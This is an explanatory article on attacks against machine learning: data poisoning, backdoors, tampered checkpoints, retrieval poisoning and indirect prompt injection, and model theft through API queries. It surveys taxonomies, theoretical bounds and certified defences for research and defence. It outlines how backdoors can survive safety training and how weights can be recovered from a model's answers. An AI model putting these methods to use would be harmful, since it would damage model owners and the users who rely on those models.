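# Training data poisoning and model theft: attacks on the integrity and confidentiality of machine learning systems

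## Training data and models as targets, and the difference between integrity and confidentiality

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples, instead of having programmers write out the rules. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam, and the language models behind chatbots learn from enormous collections of text. The result is a model, which consists of a design and a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs suit the examples. Anyone who has the design and the weights can run the model.

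An attacker can therefore target the training data and the model as well as the running service. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Model theft means obtaining a model's weights, or a working copy of the model, without permission. It is disputed whether copying a model from its answers is legally theft. In computer security terms, poisoning attacks integrity and theft attacks confidentiality.

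### How a model comes about

Developers of large language models collect large amounts of data, much of it from the public web, because performance tends to improve with the amount. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate by Hoffmann and co-workers that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of computing power in training. That is too much text for people to read before training. Public datasets also often contain only labels and web addresses instead of a fixed copy of the data. The developer then downloads the contents from other people's servers, and anyone who controls one of those addresses on the day of the download can change what the developer receives from it.

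In pretraining, the model learns from this text to predict the next token. It is then fine-tuned on much smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, which contain example answers written by people and comparisons in which people mark the answer they prefer. A separate model learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. These later datasets may have many contributors, each of whom can write to the data. A company that builds a product on the model may fine-tune it again on its own data.

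A developer can deploy a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and giving customers access through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns answers, or by releasing the weights for anyone to download. Through an API, outsiders see only the answers, sometimes with their probabilities, and only as many as the provider allows. Anyone who downloads the weights has the whole model and can also alter a copy and offer it to others.

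Outsiders, then, mostly write at the beginning of this process and read at the end. An intruder on the developer's servers can do both at any stage. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the computing platform to older cybersecurity taxonomies. Their classification therefore largely excludes the simplest form of model theft, copying the weights file.

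### Four kinds of attack

Data or a model has integrity when nobody has altered it without authority and it behaves as its owner intended. It is confidential when only people with permission know its contents. A service is available when legitimate users get timely and reliable access to it. Someone who slows a model down for other users by sending it inputs that require far more computation than usual attacks availability without altering or learning anything.

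The table has four cells, one for each combination of integrity or confidentiality with training data or models. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or a small patch in an image.

| | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning. Someone buys a lapsed web domain on a dataset's list of image addresses and puts mislabelled pictures there before the next developer downloads the set. | Extraction of memorised text, and membership inference. A user types the start of a sentence about a private person, and the model completes it with her phone number. |
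| Model | A tampered checkpoint. A company downloads a free pretrained model in which the uploader has planted a backdoor. | Model theft. A competitor sends a hosted model a great many questions and trains a model of its own on the answers. |

Attacks on the confidentiality of training data work because models memorise some of what they learn from. In training data extraction, the attacker prompts a generative model until it reproduces text from its training set. Carlini and co-workers planted artificial, easily recognised strings in the data and then recovered them from the model, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as the first practical demonstration on language models. Later researchers gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, opening text to continue and sorted the continuations to find those that came from the training set. Attackers who already know more can extract more. For example,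 researchers have started from a single sentence of a New York Times article and extracted further fragments from language models step by step.

Membership inference has a narrower aim, to find out whether a particular record was in the training set at all. That can be damaging enough. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership amounts to a diagnosis. The simplest method uses the loss, the measure of error that training drives down. Loss tends to be lower on examples the model has trained on, so the attacker guesses that a record was a member if

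ℓ(f(x), y) < τ

where f(x) is the model's output for record x, y is the correct output, ℓ is the loss and τ is a threshold, typically the average loss on training examples. More elaborate attacks train imitations of the target, called shadow models, some with the record and some without, and test which group the target's confidence fits better. Extraction makes use of membership inference too, to separate remembered text from invented text.

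Differential privacy is a family of methods that add noise so that no single record can influence the result by more than a set amount. This mathematically bounds how successful membership inference can be. It does not guarantee protection against copying the model, because it protects the records and not the weights.

A poisoner changes only the data and relies on someone else's training run for the attack to take effect, whereas someone who tampers with a checkpoint edits or retrains the model directly and checks that the backdoor works before passing it on. Vassilev and colleagues report that some backdoors planted this way persisted after the recipient fine-tuned the model, and that others persisted through additional safety training.

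Poisoning and model theft are worth studying together because an outsider without access to the developer's organisation can attempt either, and because both target what the developer is trying to build. Training data extraction and membership inference mainly harm the people whose records are in the data, and they require different defences. Tampering with a checkpoint works only if the victim accepts a model from the attacker, but the resulting backdoor can behave much like one from poisoned data, so experiments on tampered models are also relevant to poisoning. Attacks from different categories can also be combined, as when researchers used poisoning to make a model leak more about its training data.

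### How poisoning and theft differ in practice

Poisoning harms the people who rely on the model and, through them, its owner. If other companies have built on the model, the fault can spread to their products. Theft doesn't affect users at first, because the victim model (the one being copied) answers exactly as before. It harms the owner, who paid for the data and training and no longer has sole control of the model. Theft may also harm users later. Vassilev and colleagues point out that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since someone who knows the weights and architecture can devise more powerful ones.

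Crude poisoning shows up early because it makes the model worse at everything, including the developer's routine tests. A backdoor can pass those tests and do no harm until its trigger appears in use, which may be long after the bad data went in. Theft may never be noticed. An attacker can copy a model by sending it queries and collecting the answers, and normal use of the service also consists of sending queries. Providers can look for suspicious patterns and limit the number of queries, but a determined and well-funded attacker can get around both measures.

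A developer can in principle repair a poisoned model by removing the bad examples and retraining, or try to remove the backdoor by further fine-tuning or by pruning parts of the network. "Poison forensics" methods trace misbehaviour in a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. All of this depends on noticing that something is wrong, which can be hard. Khaddaj and co-workers showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The owner of a stolen model has no remedy equivalent to retraining. The owner can close accounts and stop further copying, but can't remove the existing copy unless a court can reach whoever holds it.

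Poisoning and model theft require almost opposite kinds of access. A poisoner needs to be able to add to or change some of the training data, but doesn't need to query the model. For a backdoor, the attacker usually also has to get the trigger into later inputs. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about predictive models, call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. The attacker wouldn't have to insert the trigger if it were something ordinary users are bound to type, such as the name of a well-known company. A model thief doesn't need to influence training, and can either try to copy the model through queries, which any paying customer can make, or gain access to the machines that store the weights.

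### From spam filters to the NIST taxonomy

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave an early classification of these attacks along three axes. Its running example was an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and probe the learner or analyse it offline. The second, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which get an intrusion classified as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many false alarms and missed intrusions that the system becomes unusable. The third, specificity, ranges from attacks on one chosen input to attacks that seek any failure at all.

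Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrated the scheme with a spam filter. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks at single words and ignores their order cannot tell the two apart. If it retrains on the harmless messages before the spam arrives, it learns to treat those words as harmless and lets the spam through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer mixes ordinary words into obvious spam, and after retraining the filter starts to block normal mail. The 2010 version also narrowed availability to denial of service, usually through false positives, which are harmless inputs that the filter classifies as hostile.

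Neither version had a category for attacks that reveal secrets. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues mentioned that an attack might make a learner "report information about its internal state", but their table has no column for it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2006 paper, added privacy as a further violation and acknowledged that the original scheme had not captured it. Their definition covers the secrets of a system's users, which an attacker might infer from the filter's responses, but not theft of the model itself.

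*SoK* (short for systematisation of knowledge), by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), used the classical triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and applied confidentiality to the model's structure and parameters as well as to the data. Tramèr and co-workers had already copied models from several online services by querying them. *SoK* distinguishes confidentiality from privacy by who distrusts whom. An owner who does not trust the customers wants the model kept confidential, while patients who do not trust the owner or the other users want their records kept private.

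NIST's own effort began with the draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), replaced it. NIST published a full edition in January 2024 and a revised one, AI 100-2e2025 (Vassilev and colleagues), in March 2025. The revised edition is still current as of December 2026.

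The 2025 edition treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones. It lists three attacker goals for both: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For generative systems it adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs. It also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. Poisoning requires "training data control" and model extraction requires "query access". This is more informative than the old division into causative and exploratory attacks, which grouped evading a filter with copying a model. One technique can serve several goals. Poisoning, for instance, enables misuse when it teaches a model to drop its refusals whenever it sees a certain word.

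A more recent survey by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, adds governance and regulation to the triad. These are duties of organisations rather than properties that an attacker breaks, so adding them barely changes how to classify attacks.

### Where the classifications disagree

Researchers disagree about whether poisoning that only ruins accuracy is an attack on integrity or availability. Vassilev and colleagues classify it under availability. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* and reserve integrity for targeted poisoning and backdoors. The practical argument for this is that a spam filter that errs everywhere might as well be switched off. Papernot and colleagues classify poisoning under integrity. They consider availability "ill defined for a model in isolation" and meaningful only for the system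 around it, though they grant that an attacker with unlimited control of the training data could make that system wholly unavailable.

Even similar attacks can be classified differently. Huang and colleagues describe adding junk traffic to a network while its monitor is learning, so that the monitor later misses a flood of hostile traffic. They class this as an integrity attack because the outcome is a missed attack. Vassilev's group discuss a similar attack on industrial control systems under availability. In that attack, the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and real attacks then go undetected.

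Much of the disagreement over whether poisoning violates integrity or availability comes from different definitions of integrity. Barreno and colleagues define it by whether an intruder reaches the assets behind a filter, which suits a gatekeeper but makes little sense for a translation system. Later authors mean the integrity of the model's outputs. A third test is whether somebody altered the training data without authority. By that test, every poisoning attack violates integrity regardless of its effect on accuracy, and lost availability is one possible consequence. This seems the better rule for weighing evidence, since the same access to the same data may or may not lead to that loss.

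The disagreement over confidentiality is mostly about words. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that traditional cybersecurity uses that term, but they follow their own field in using "privacy" for both data and models. They therefore class the theft of a company's weights as a privacy compromise, and add a footnote because this usage is confusing. Terms for tampered checkpoints also differ. NIST calls the tampering "model poisoning" and treats it as a type of poisoning, while Zhao and colleagues call it a model attack and use "poisoning" only for data.

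### Poisoned training data and contaminated retrieval

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's context, the text it processes before replying. This does not change the model's weights. Somebody who can edit one of those passages can influence the answer without touching the training data, and Vassilev and colleagues give this ability a separate name, "resource control".

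A retrieved page can do damage if it is false and the model repeats it. It can also contain instructions that the model follows in place of the user's, which is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instructions. Injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev's group compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for data.

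Researchers also use the term "poisoning" for attacks that do not alter training data. In "knowledge base poisoning", an attacker plants documents in the store that a retrieval system searches. PoisonedRAG is one such attack, and Phantom is another that needs only a single planted document. If the system only retrieves a planted document, deleting it removes its influence from the next answer. If a model has already trained on the document, its influence remains until the developer retrains or repairs the model.

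The same page can reach a chatbot through search this year and enter its successor's training data the next. When a chatbot repeats a planted falsehood, the answer alone does not show whether the falsehood came from search or from training. An investigator has to find out whether the system searched before answering, or ask the same model the question with search turned off.

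## What mathematics shows about poisoned training data

A theorem about poisoning covers every attack that satisfies its assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried, while an experiment covers only the attacks the researchers ran. But theorems need simplified learners or strong assumptions about the data, and few apply directly to large language models.

### The contamination model

Statisticians describe poisoned data as a mixture. With probability 1 − ε a training example comes from the clean distribution P, and with probability ε it comes from Q, a distribution of the attacker's choosing:

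training distribution = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Here ε is the poison rate. The learner sees the examples but doesn't know which of the two distributions each one came from.

Even a tiny poisoned fraction ε can do harm if the learner relies on averages. If 1,000 values average 0, adding a single value of 1,001 moves the mean to 1, and a larger value would move it further, without limit. The median, the middle value in order of size, only moves from halfway between the 500th and 501st values to the 501st. An attacker would have to add about 1,000 values to push the median beyond all the clean ones. Ordinary training resembles the mean in this respect because it minimises the average loss over all examples.

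Robust methods such as the median reduce the damage but can't eliminate it. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1988 that if an attacker controls a share ε of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε/(1 − ε), except on trivial problems. More data or computing power doesn't help. To see why, suppose two rules for recognising spam disagree only on one kind of message, which makes up a share r of all mail. Correctly labelled examples of that kind make up (1 − ε)r of the training data. The attacker uses the entire share ε for messages of the same kind with the opposite label. If ε = (1 − ε)r, both labels appear equally often on these messages, and the data look the same whichever rule is true. The learner has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of r, which equals ε/(1 − ε).

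By this bound, poisoning 1% of the data forces an error rate of only about 1%. An attacker can do far more damage to one chosen input. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who sees both the training sample and the test case before altering a share ε of the sample. The bounds depend on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the learner's available rules can label in every possible way. Hanneke and co-workers had already shown that the best achievable error is of order dε if one of the rules is always right. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that if no rule is always right, the smallest achievable excess error over the best rule is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors.

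The factor d appears because the attacker can concentrate the poison. If there are d coins, each with its own bias and 1/d of the recorded tosses, an attacker who targets one coin can falsify a share dε of its tosses. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01%, dε is 1% and the √(dε) guarantee is 10%, ignoring constants. This guarantee also requires a learner that makes some choices at random. If a coin is nearly fair, changing about √n of n tosses can reverse the majority, so an attacker can make a deterministic learner wrong almost every time. For a large neural network, d is so large that these bounds allow any error rate.

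### How damage grows with the poison rate

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how quickly a model deteriorates when the poison is fairly ordinary, which worst-case bounds don't show. They compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token, on the same clean text and calculated the relative increase, Δ.

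If the loss is smooth, theory predicts that Δ grows as ε². Consider a model with one weight θ, a clean loss of θ²/2 and a poison loss of (θ − 10)²/2. Training on the mixture gives θ = 10ε, where the clean loss is 50ε². One per cent poison therefore costs 0.005 and two per cent costs 0.02, four times as much. The weight moves in proportion to ε, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move costs only its square. For a model with many weights, Halder and colleagues derive

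Δ ≈ ½ε² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

where g is the difference between the gradients of the poison loss and the clean loss at the clean optimum, H is the curvature of the training loss there, and G is the curvature of the loss on the test text. The damage is greatest in directions where the training loss curves only slightly, because a small push moves the weights a long way. The proof requires the losses to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near the optimum. It also holds Q fixed as ε shrinks. In the example of the mean, by contrast, the attacker could compensate for a low poison rate with a more extreme value.

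Halder and colleagues' measurements didn't fit the prediction. They trained models with between 135 million and 1.29 billion weights on web text, and inserted chat exchanges in which the assistant replied with gibberish or switched to French. The results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, with an exponent a that was not a whole number. The user's message in each poisoned exchange contained a fixed trigger, but the fitted curves use only clean text, so they measure general degradation and not whether a backdoor worked. The poison rates were also higher than in work on backdoors, where experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the rate.

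Halder and colleagues explain the fractional exponent with heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter. In their model, the chance that a value exceeds t is 1/t^q, so a smaller q means a heavier tail. For q = 2, one value in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. A learner can limit the effect of poison by clipping values above a threshold τ. A low threshold discards real information in the rare examples, which adds an error of about 1/τ^(q−1) to the estimate. A high threshold lets poison shift the estimate by about ετ. The two errors are equal when τ = ε^(−1/q). Damage scales with the square of the shift, so at this threshold it grows as ε^(2−2/q). The exponent is 1.5 for q = 4 and 1 for q = 2, and it approaches 2 as the tail gets lighter.

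This calculation assumes plentiful data. If the amount of data per weight stays limited as ε shrinks, the exponent becomes q/(q+2), or one half for q = 2, because a single poisoned example can influence a weight more than the few clean examples that affect it. At a poison rate ε of one in 10,000, ε² is one in 100 million and √ε is one in 100. Simulations matched both exponents.

These results are exact only for a simplified linear regression. To connect them to language models, Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like clipping, since training quickly learns the directions in which the loss is steep and barely reaches the flat ones. They found signs of the necessary heavy tail in a model with 168 million weights, but they have to assume that training stops near the point where lost information and poison balance. They call the link a modelling hypothesis. A more ordinary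 explanation for an exponent between 1 and 2 is that training stopped before the loss reached its minimum, which adds a term proportional to ε. Over a limited range, a sum of ε and ε² terms can look like a single power between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the results for their larger models. The fitted exponent also changes with training time and model size, so one can't assume it holds for a much larger model.

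### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

An attacker with a particular goal would not choose poison at random. The attacker's task is to

choose D′ from T(D) to maximise J(θ′), where θ′ minimises L(θ; D′)

Here D is the clean dataset, T(D) contains every dataset the attacker could turn it into, L is the training loss and J measures the attacker's success, for example by the number of test errors. The attacker chooses the data first, and the learner then fits the weights to that data. The problem is hard to solve because testing even one candidate dataset requires training a model on it, which for a large language model would mean another pretraining run. Researchers found a way to follow the gradient of J for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

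The same problem matters to defenders, because showing that J stays below some value for every dataset in T(D) gives them a guarantee, called a certificate, against all the attacks that T(D) allows.

### Certificates

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates without solving the attacker's problem. They split the training data into slices, train a separate classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. A fixed calculation on each example's contents determines its slice, so adding an example doesn't move the others. Adding or removing one example therefore affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote.

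Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote 620 to 380 that an email is spam. Each vote the attacker flips narrows the gap of 240 by two, so forcing a tie takes about 120 poisoned examples, each in a different slice. In general, the certificate is half the gap between the top two classes, rounded down, with a small adjustment for the tie-breaking rule. Altering an existing example counts as two changes because the original leaves one slice and the altered version may land in another, so 60 alterations might be enough to force a tie.

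The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker designs the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the classifiers without poisoned data. But it only guarantees that the vote stays the same, and the vote may have been wrong to begin with. Levine and Feizi's results also show that smaller slices produce worse classifiers. The last column gives the number of training images an attacker can add or remove with the vote still guaranteed to be correct on at least half the test images.

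| Training data | Slices | Accuracy without poison | Certified changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |

With 1,000 slices of CIFAR-10, each classifier trains on about 50 photographs, and their vote misclassifies more than half the test images even without poison. The method works much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels. In that case, 1,000 slices gave 89.02% accuracy and a certificate of 392 changed labels.

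This drawback may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task requires at least n clean examples, a learner with N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its classifiers need as few examples as possible to learn the task.

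Other methods certify an ordinary training run without splitting the data. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) calculate, at each training step, a region that contains all the weights the permitted poisoning could produce. The method is sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe model, but incomplete, because the region may be too large to certify a model that is safe.

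*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method that is both sound and complete. It expresses the poisoning, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, in which some variables are whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether the attacker changes a given example. Solving the problem gives both the worst possible attack and an exact guarantee, for one set of starting weights and one order of the data. The method was tested on single-layer linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could identify the worst attack and prove it was the worst within an hour only when fewer than six labels were changed. With six or more, it still gave a valid bound, whereas earlier incomplete methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all these tests.

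Neither approach is practical for large language models yet. Voting can certify resistance to at most half as many added documents as there are slices, so a guarantee against 100 added documents would take at least 200 language models, each trained on a fraction of the text. The developer would also have to run all of them for every answer and find a way to count votes when replies are worded differently. The exact method has to represent every weight at every training step, and the time needed to solve the resulting problem can grow exponentially with its size.

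### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Certificates limit what poisoned data can do during training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a customer who inspects a finished model can miss a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

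One backdoor construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if so. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find any input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to make such a backdoor persist through further training by gradient descent.

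The signature check might be visible to someone who reads the weights. A second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through randomly chosen functions and trains only the final layer. The company follows the training procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. To distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones, the customer would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because an efficient solution would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. "Undetectable" here means that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a normally trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A similar construction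 for networks with one hidden layer relies on the hardness of Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few of many variables.

These constructions that hide backdoors in the weights don't cover ordinary pretrained models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that they need a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that extending them to arbitrary networks depends on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) went beyond the 2022 result with backdoors that no test can detect, whatever its computing power.

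For data poisoning, the more important limitation is that the attacker in the 2022 paper trains the model. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors from poisoned data would probably be detectable. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a related result about reconstructing the trigger rule, which determines which inputs set off the backdoor. If the model learns the rule only from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

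Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using trigger rules for sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 positions, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. The theorem doesn't help a defender who has no representative examples of the trigger, and obtaining those may be the hardest part. It also doesn't cover poison whose inputs the attacker has optimised against the secret rule.

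### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers wrongly on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and a user wants 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 20, and has the program work out 37 + 20 = 57, 45 − 20 = 25 and then 57 + 25 = 82. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is at most about 45%, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum, even if the program gets 37 + 45 itself wrong.

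For a machine learning model, the defender similarly replaces the suspicious input with several random ones. Each looks like an ordinary input on its own, so a model with good overall accuracy will usually answer it correctly. Adding a little noise to the suspicious input is less safe, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs near it.

To combine the answers, the defender must know something about how the correct answers relate to one another. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal works if the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Their proof holds no matter how the attacker built the model. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems. Nobody has identified a comparable structure in open-ended language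 tasks.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), the defender must instead decide, when the model receives an input, whether that input activates a backdoor. They prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the model belongs to an efficiently learnable class of functions. For the much broader class of all polynomial-size circuits, they prove that no efficient defence exists if secure program obfuscation is possible.

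## What mathematics shows about recovering a model from its answers

A hosted model calculates every answer from its weights, so each answer gives a customer some information about them. For the simplest models, a few dozen answers are enough to work out all the weights. Recovering a neural network takes far more effort, and the largest one researchers have fully recovered is tiny compared with modern language models.

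### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that estimates the probability of one of two outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Anyone who sees p can undo the conversion by taking the log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b

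This is a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. An attacker can therefore solve for all of them with d + 1 queries, as long as no equation follows from the others.

Suppose a logistic regression model has two inputs, so its log-odds are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. A customer sends it (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it returns the probabilities 0.269, 0.731 and 0.622, whose log-odds are −1, 1 and 0.5. The first query gives b = −1. The second gives w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2, and the third gives w₂ + b = 0.5, so w₂ = 1.5. The customer now has the whole model and can make predictions without paying for them. The number of queries depends only on the number of inputs, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one with the same inputs trained on a thousand.

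### Tests on commercial prediction services

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that such attacks worked on commercial services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, let customers upload data, trained models on it and answered queries through an API. All four returned precise confidence scores along with the predicted label. Google and BigML also let customers charge others to use their models.

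The researchers first attacked models on their own computers. Copying a logistic regression with two outcomes took 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's minimum price. With more than two outcomes, the equations are no longer linear, but a computer can solve them by adjusting a copy until its probabilities match the returned ones. One query per unknown weight was enough for a perfect match on the test inputs. Small neural networks with 20 hidden units were harder to copy because the adjustment can get stuck on an imperfect solution. It took 54,100 queries on average to produce a copy that agreed on every tested input.

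BigML offered decision trees, which apply a series of tests to an input and end at a "leaf" with a label and a confidence score. An attacker can't recover a tree by solving equations, but different leaves often have different scores, so the score helps to identify the leaf. The attacker changes one value in the input at a time and watches for the score to change, which reveals the threshold in one of the tree's tests. BigML also accepted incomplete inputs and returned the result from the point where the tree needed a missing value, which let the attacker recover the tree one test at a time from the top.

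In the tests on the live services, Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. The copies agreed with the originals on all tested inputs.

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adults' incomes | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 |
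| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 |

The Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. For the income model, the attackers also had to work out how Amazon sorted numerical inputs into ranges before classifying them. They did this by searching for the input values at which the output jumped.

Copying a model can also make it easier to extract its training data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed faces from a facial recognition model by querying it, but their method would have needed about 800,000 queries to reconstruct all 40 people in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy of the model and then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy.

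### Rounded answers and bare labels

Rounding the probabilities makes the equations slightly wrong. If the model with two inputs returned 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, the customer would calculate b = −0.85, w₁ = 1.69 and w₂ = 1.25 instead of −1, 2 and 1.5. In the 2016 experiments on models with several outcomes, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but the attack still worked much better than those that used only labels.

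If the API returns only a label, the attacker can search for the boundary between "yes" and "no". The attacker starts with one input of each label, queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats to close in on a boundary point. Every boundary point satisfies w·x + b = 0, so d independent points determine the weights and b up to a common factor, which doesn't affect the labels.

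Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published an attack of this kind in 2005. On Tramèr and colleagues' logistic regressions, it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations from probabilities. An alternative is to train a copy on the labels, query the inputs about which the copy is least certain, and retrain. This took 827 queries to reach more than 99% agreement with the original model. For the small neural networks, about 108,000 queries gave 99% agreement on test data. Hiding the probabilities therefore meant that copying took more queries, but didn't prevent it.

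### How a ReLU network reveals its weights

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum z = w·x + b of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. The most convenient function for an attacker is ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output changes at a constant rate with each input until a unit switches on or off, at which point the rate changes abruptly.

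Suppose one unit calculates max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the network multiplies the result by 3. When the unit is on, it adds 6 to the slope in the x₁ direction and −3 to the slope in the x₂ direction. When it is off, it adds nothing. Other units contribute the same amount to the slope just before and just after the switch, so their contributions cancel when the attacker subtracts one slope from the other. The difference is (6, −3), which is three times the unit's weights. The attacker can then find the bias b, because the weighted sum of the inputs plus b is zero where the unit switches. At the point (1, 1), 6 − 3 + b = 0, so b = −3, which is also three times the true value of −1.

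The attacker measures a slope by sending two nearly identical inputs and dividing the difference between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. The attacker can then find a switch by moving the input along a line until the slope changes.

The jump doesn't show on which side of the switch the unit is active. The functions 3·max(0, z) and 3·max(0, −z) have the same bend because they differ by 3z, a straight line. A layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible combinations of active sides, too many to try one by one if the layer is wide.

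### From one layer to many

Milli and co-workers showed in 2019 how to recover a network with one hidden layer if the attacker directly receives the slopes of its output, which some services provide to explain their predictions. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues instead estimated the slopes from ordinary outputs. Their copy agreed with the original on all test samples, although numerical errors limited how precisely they could recover the weights.

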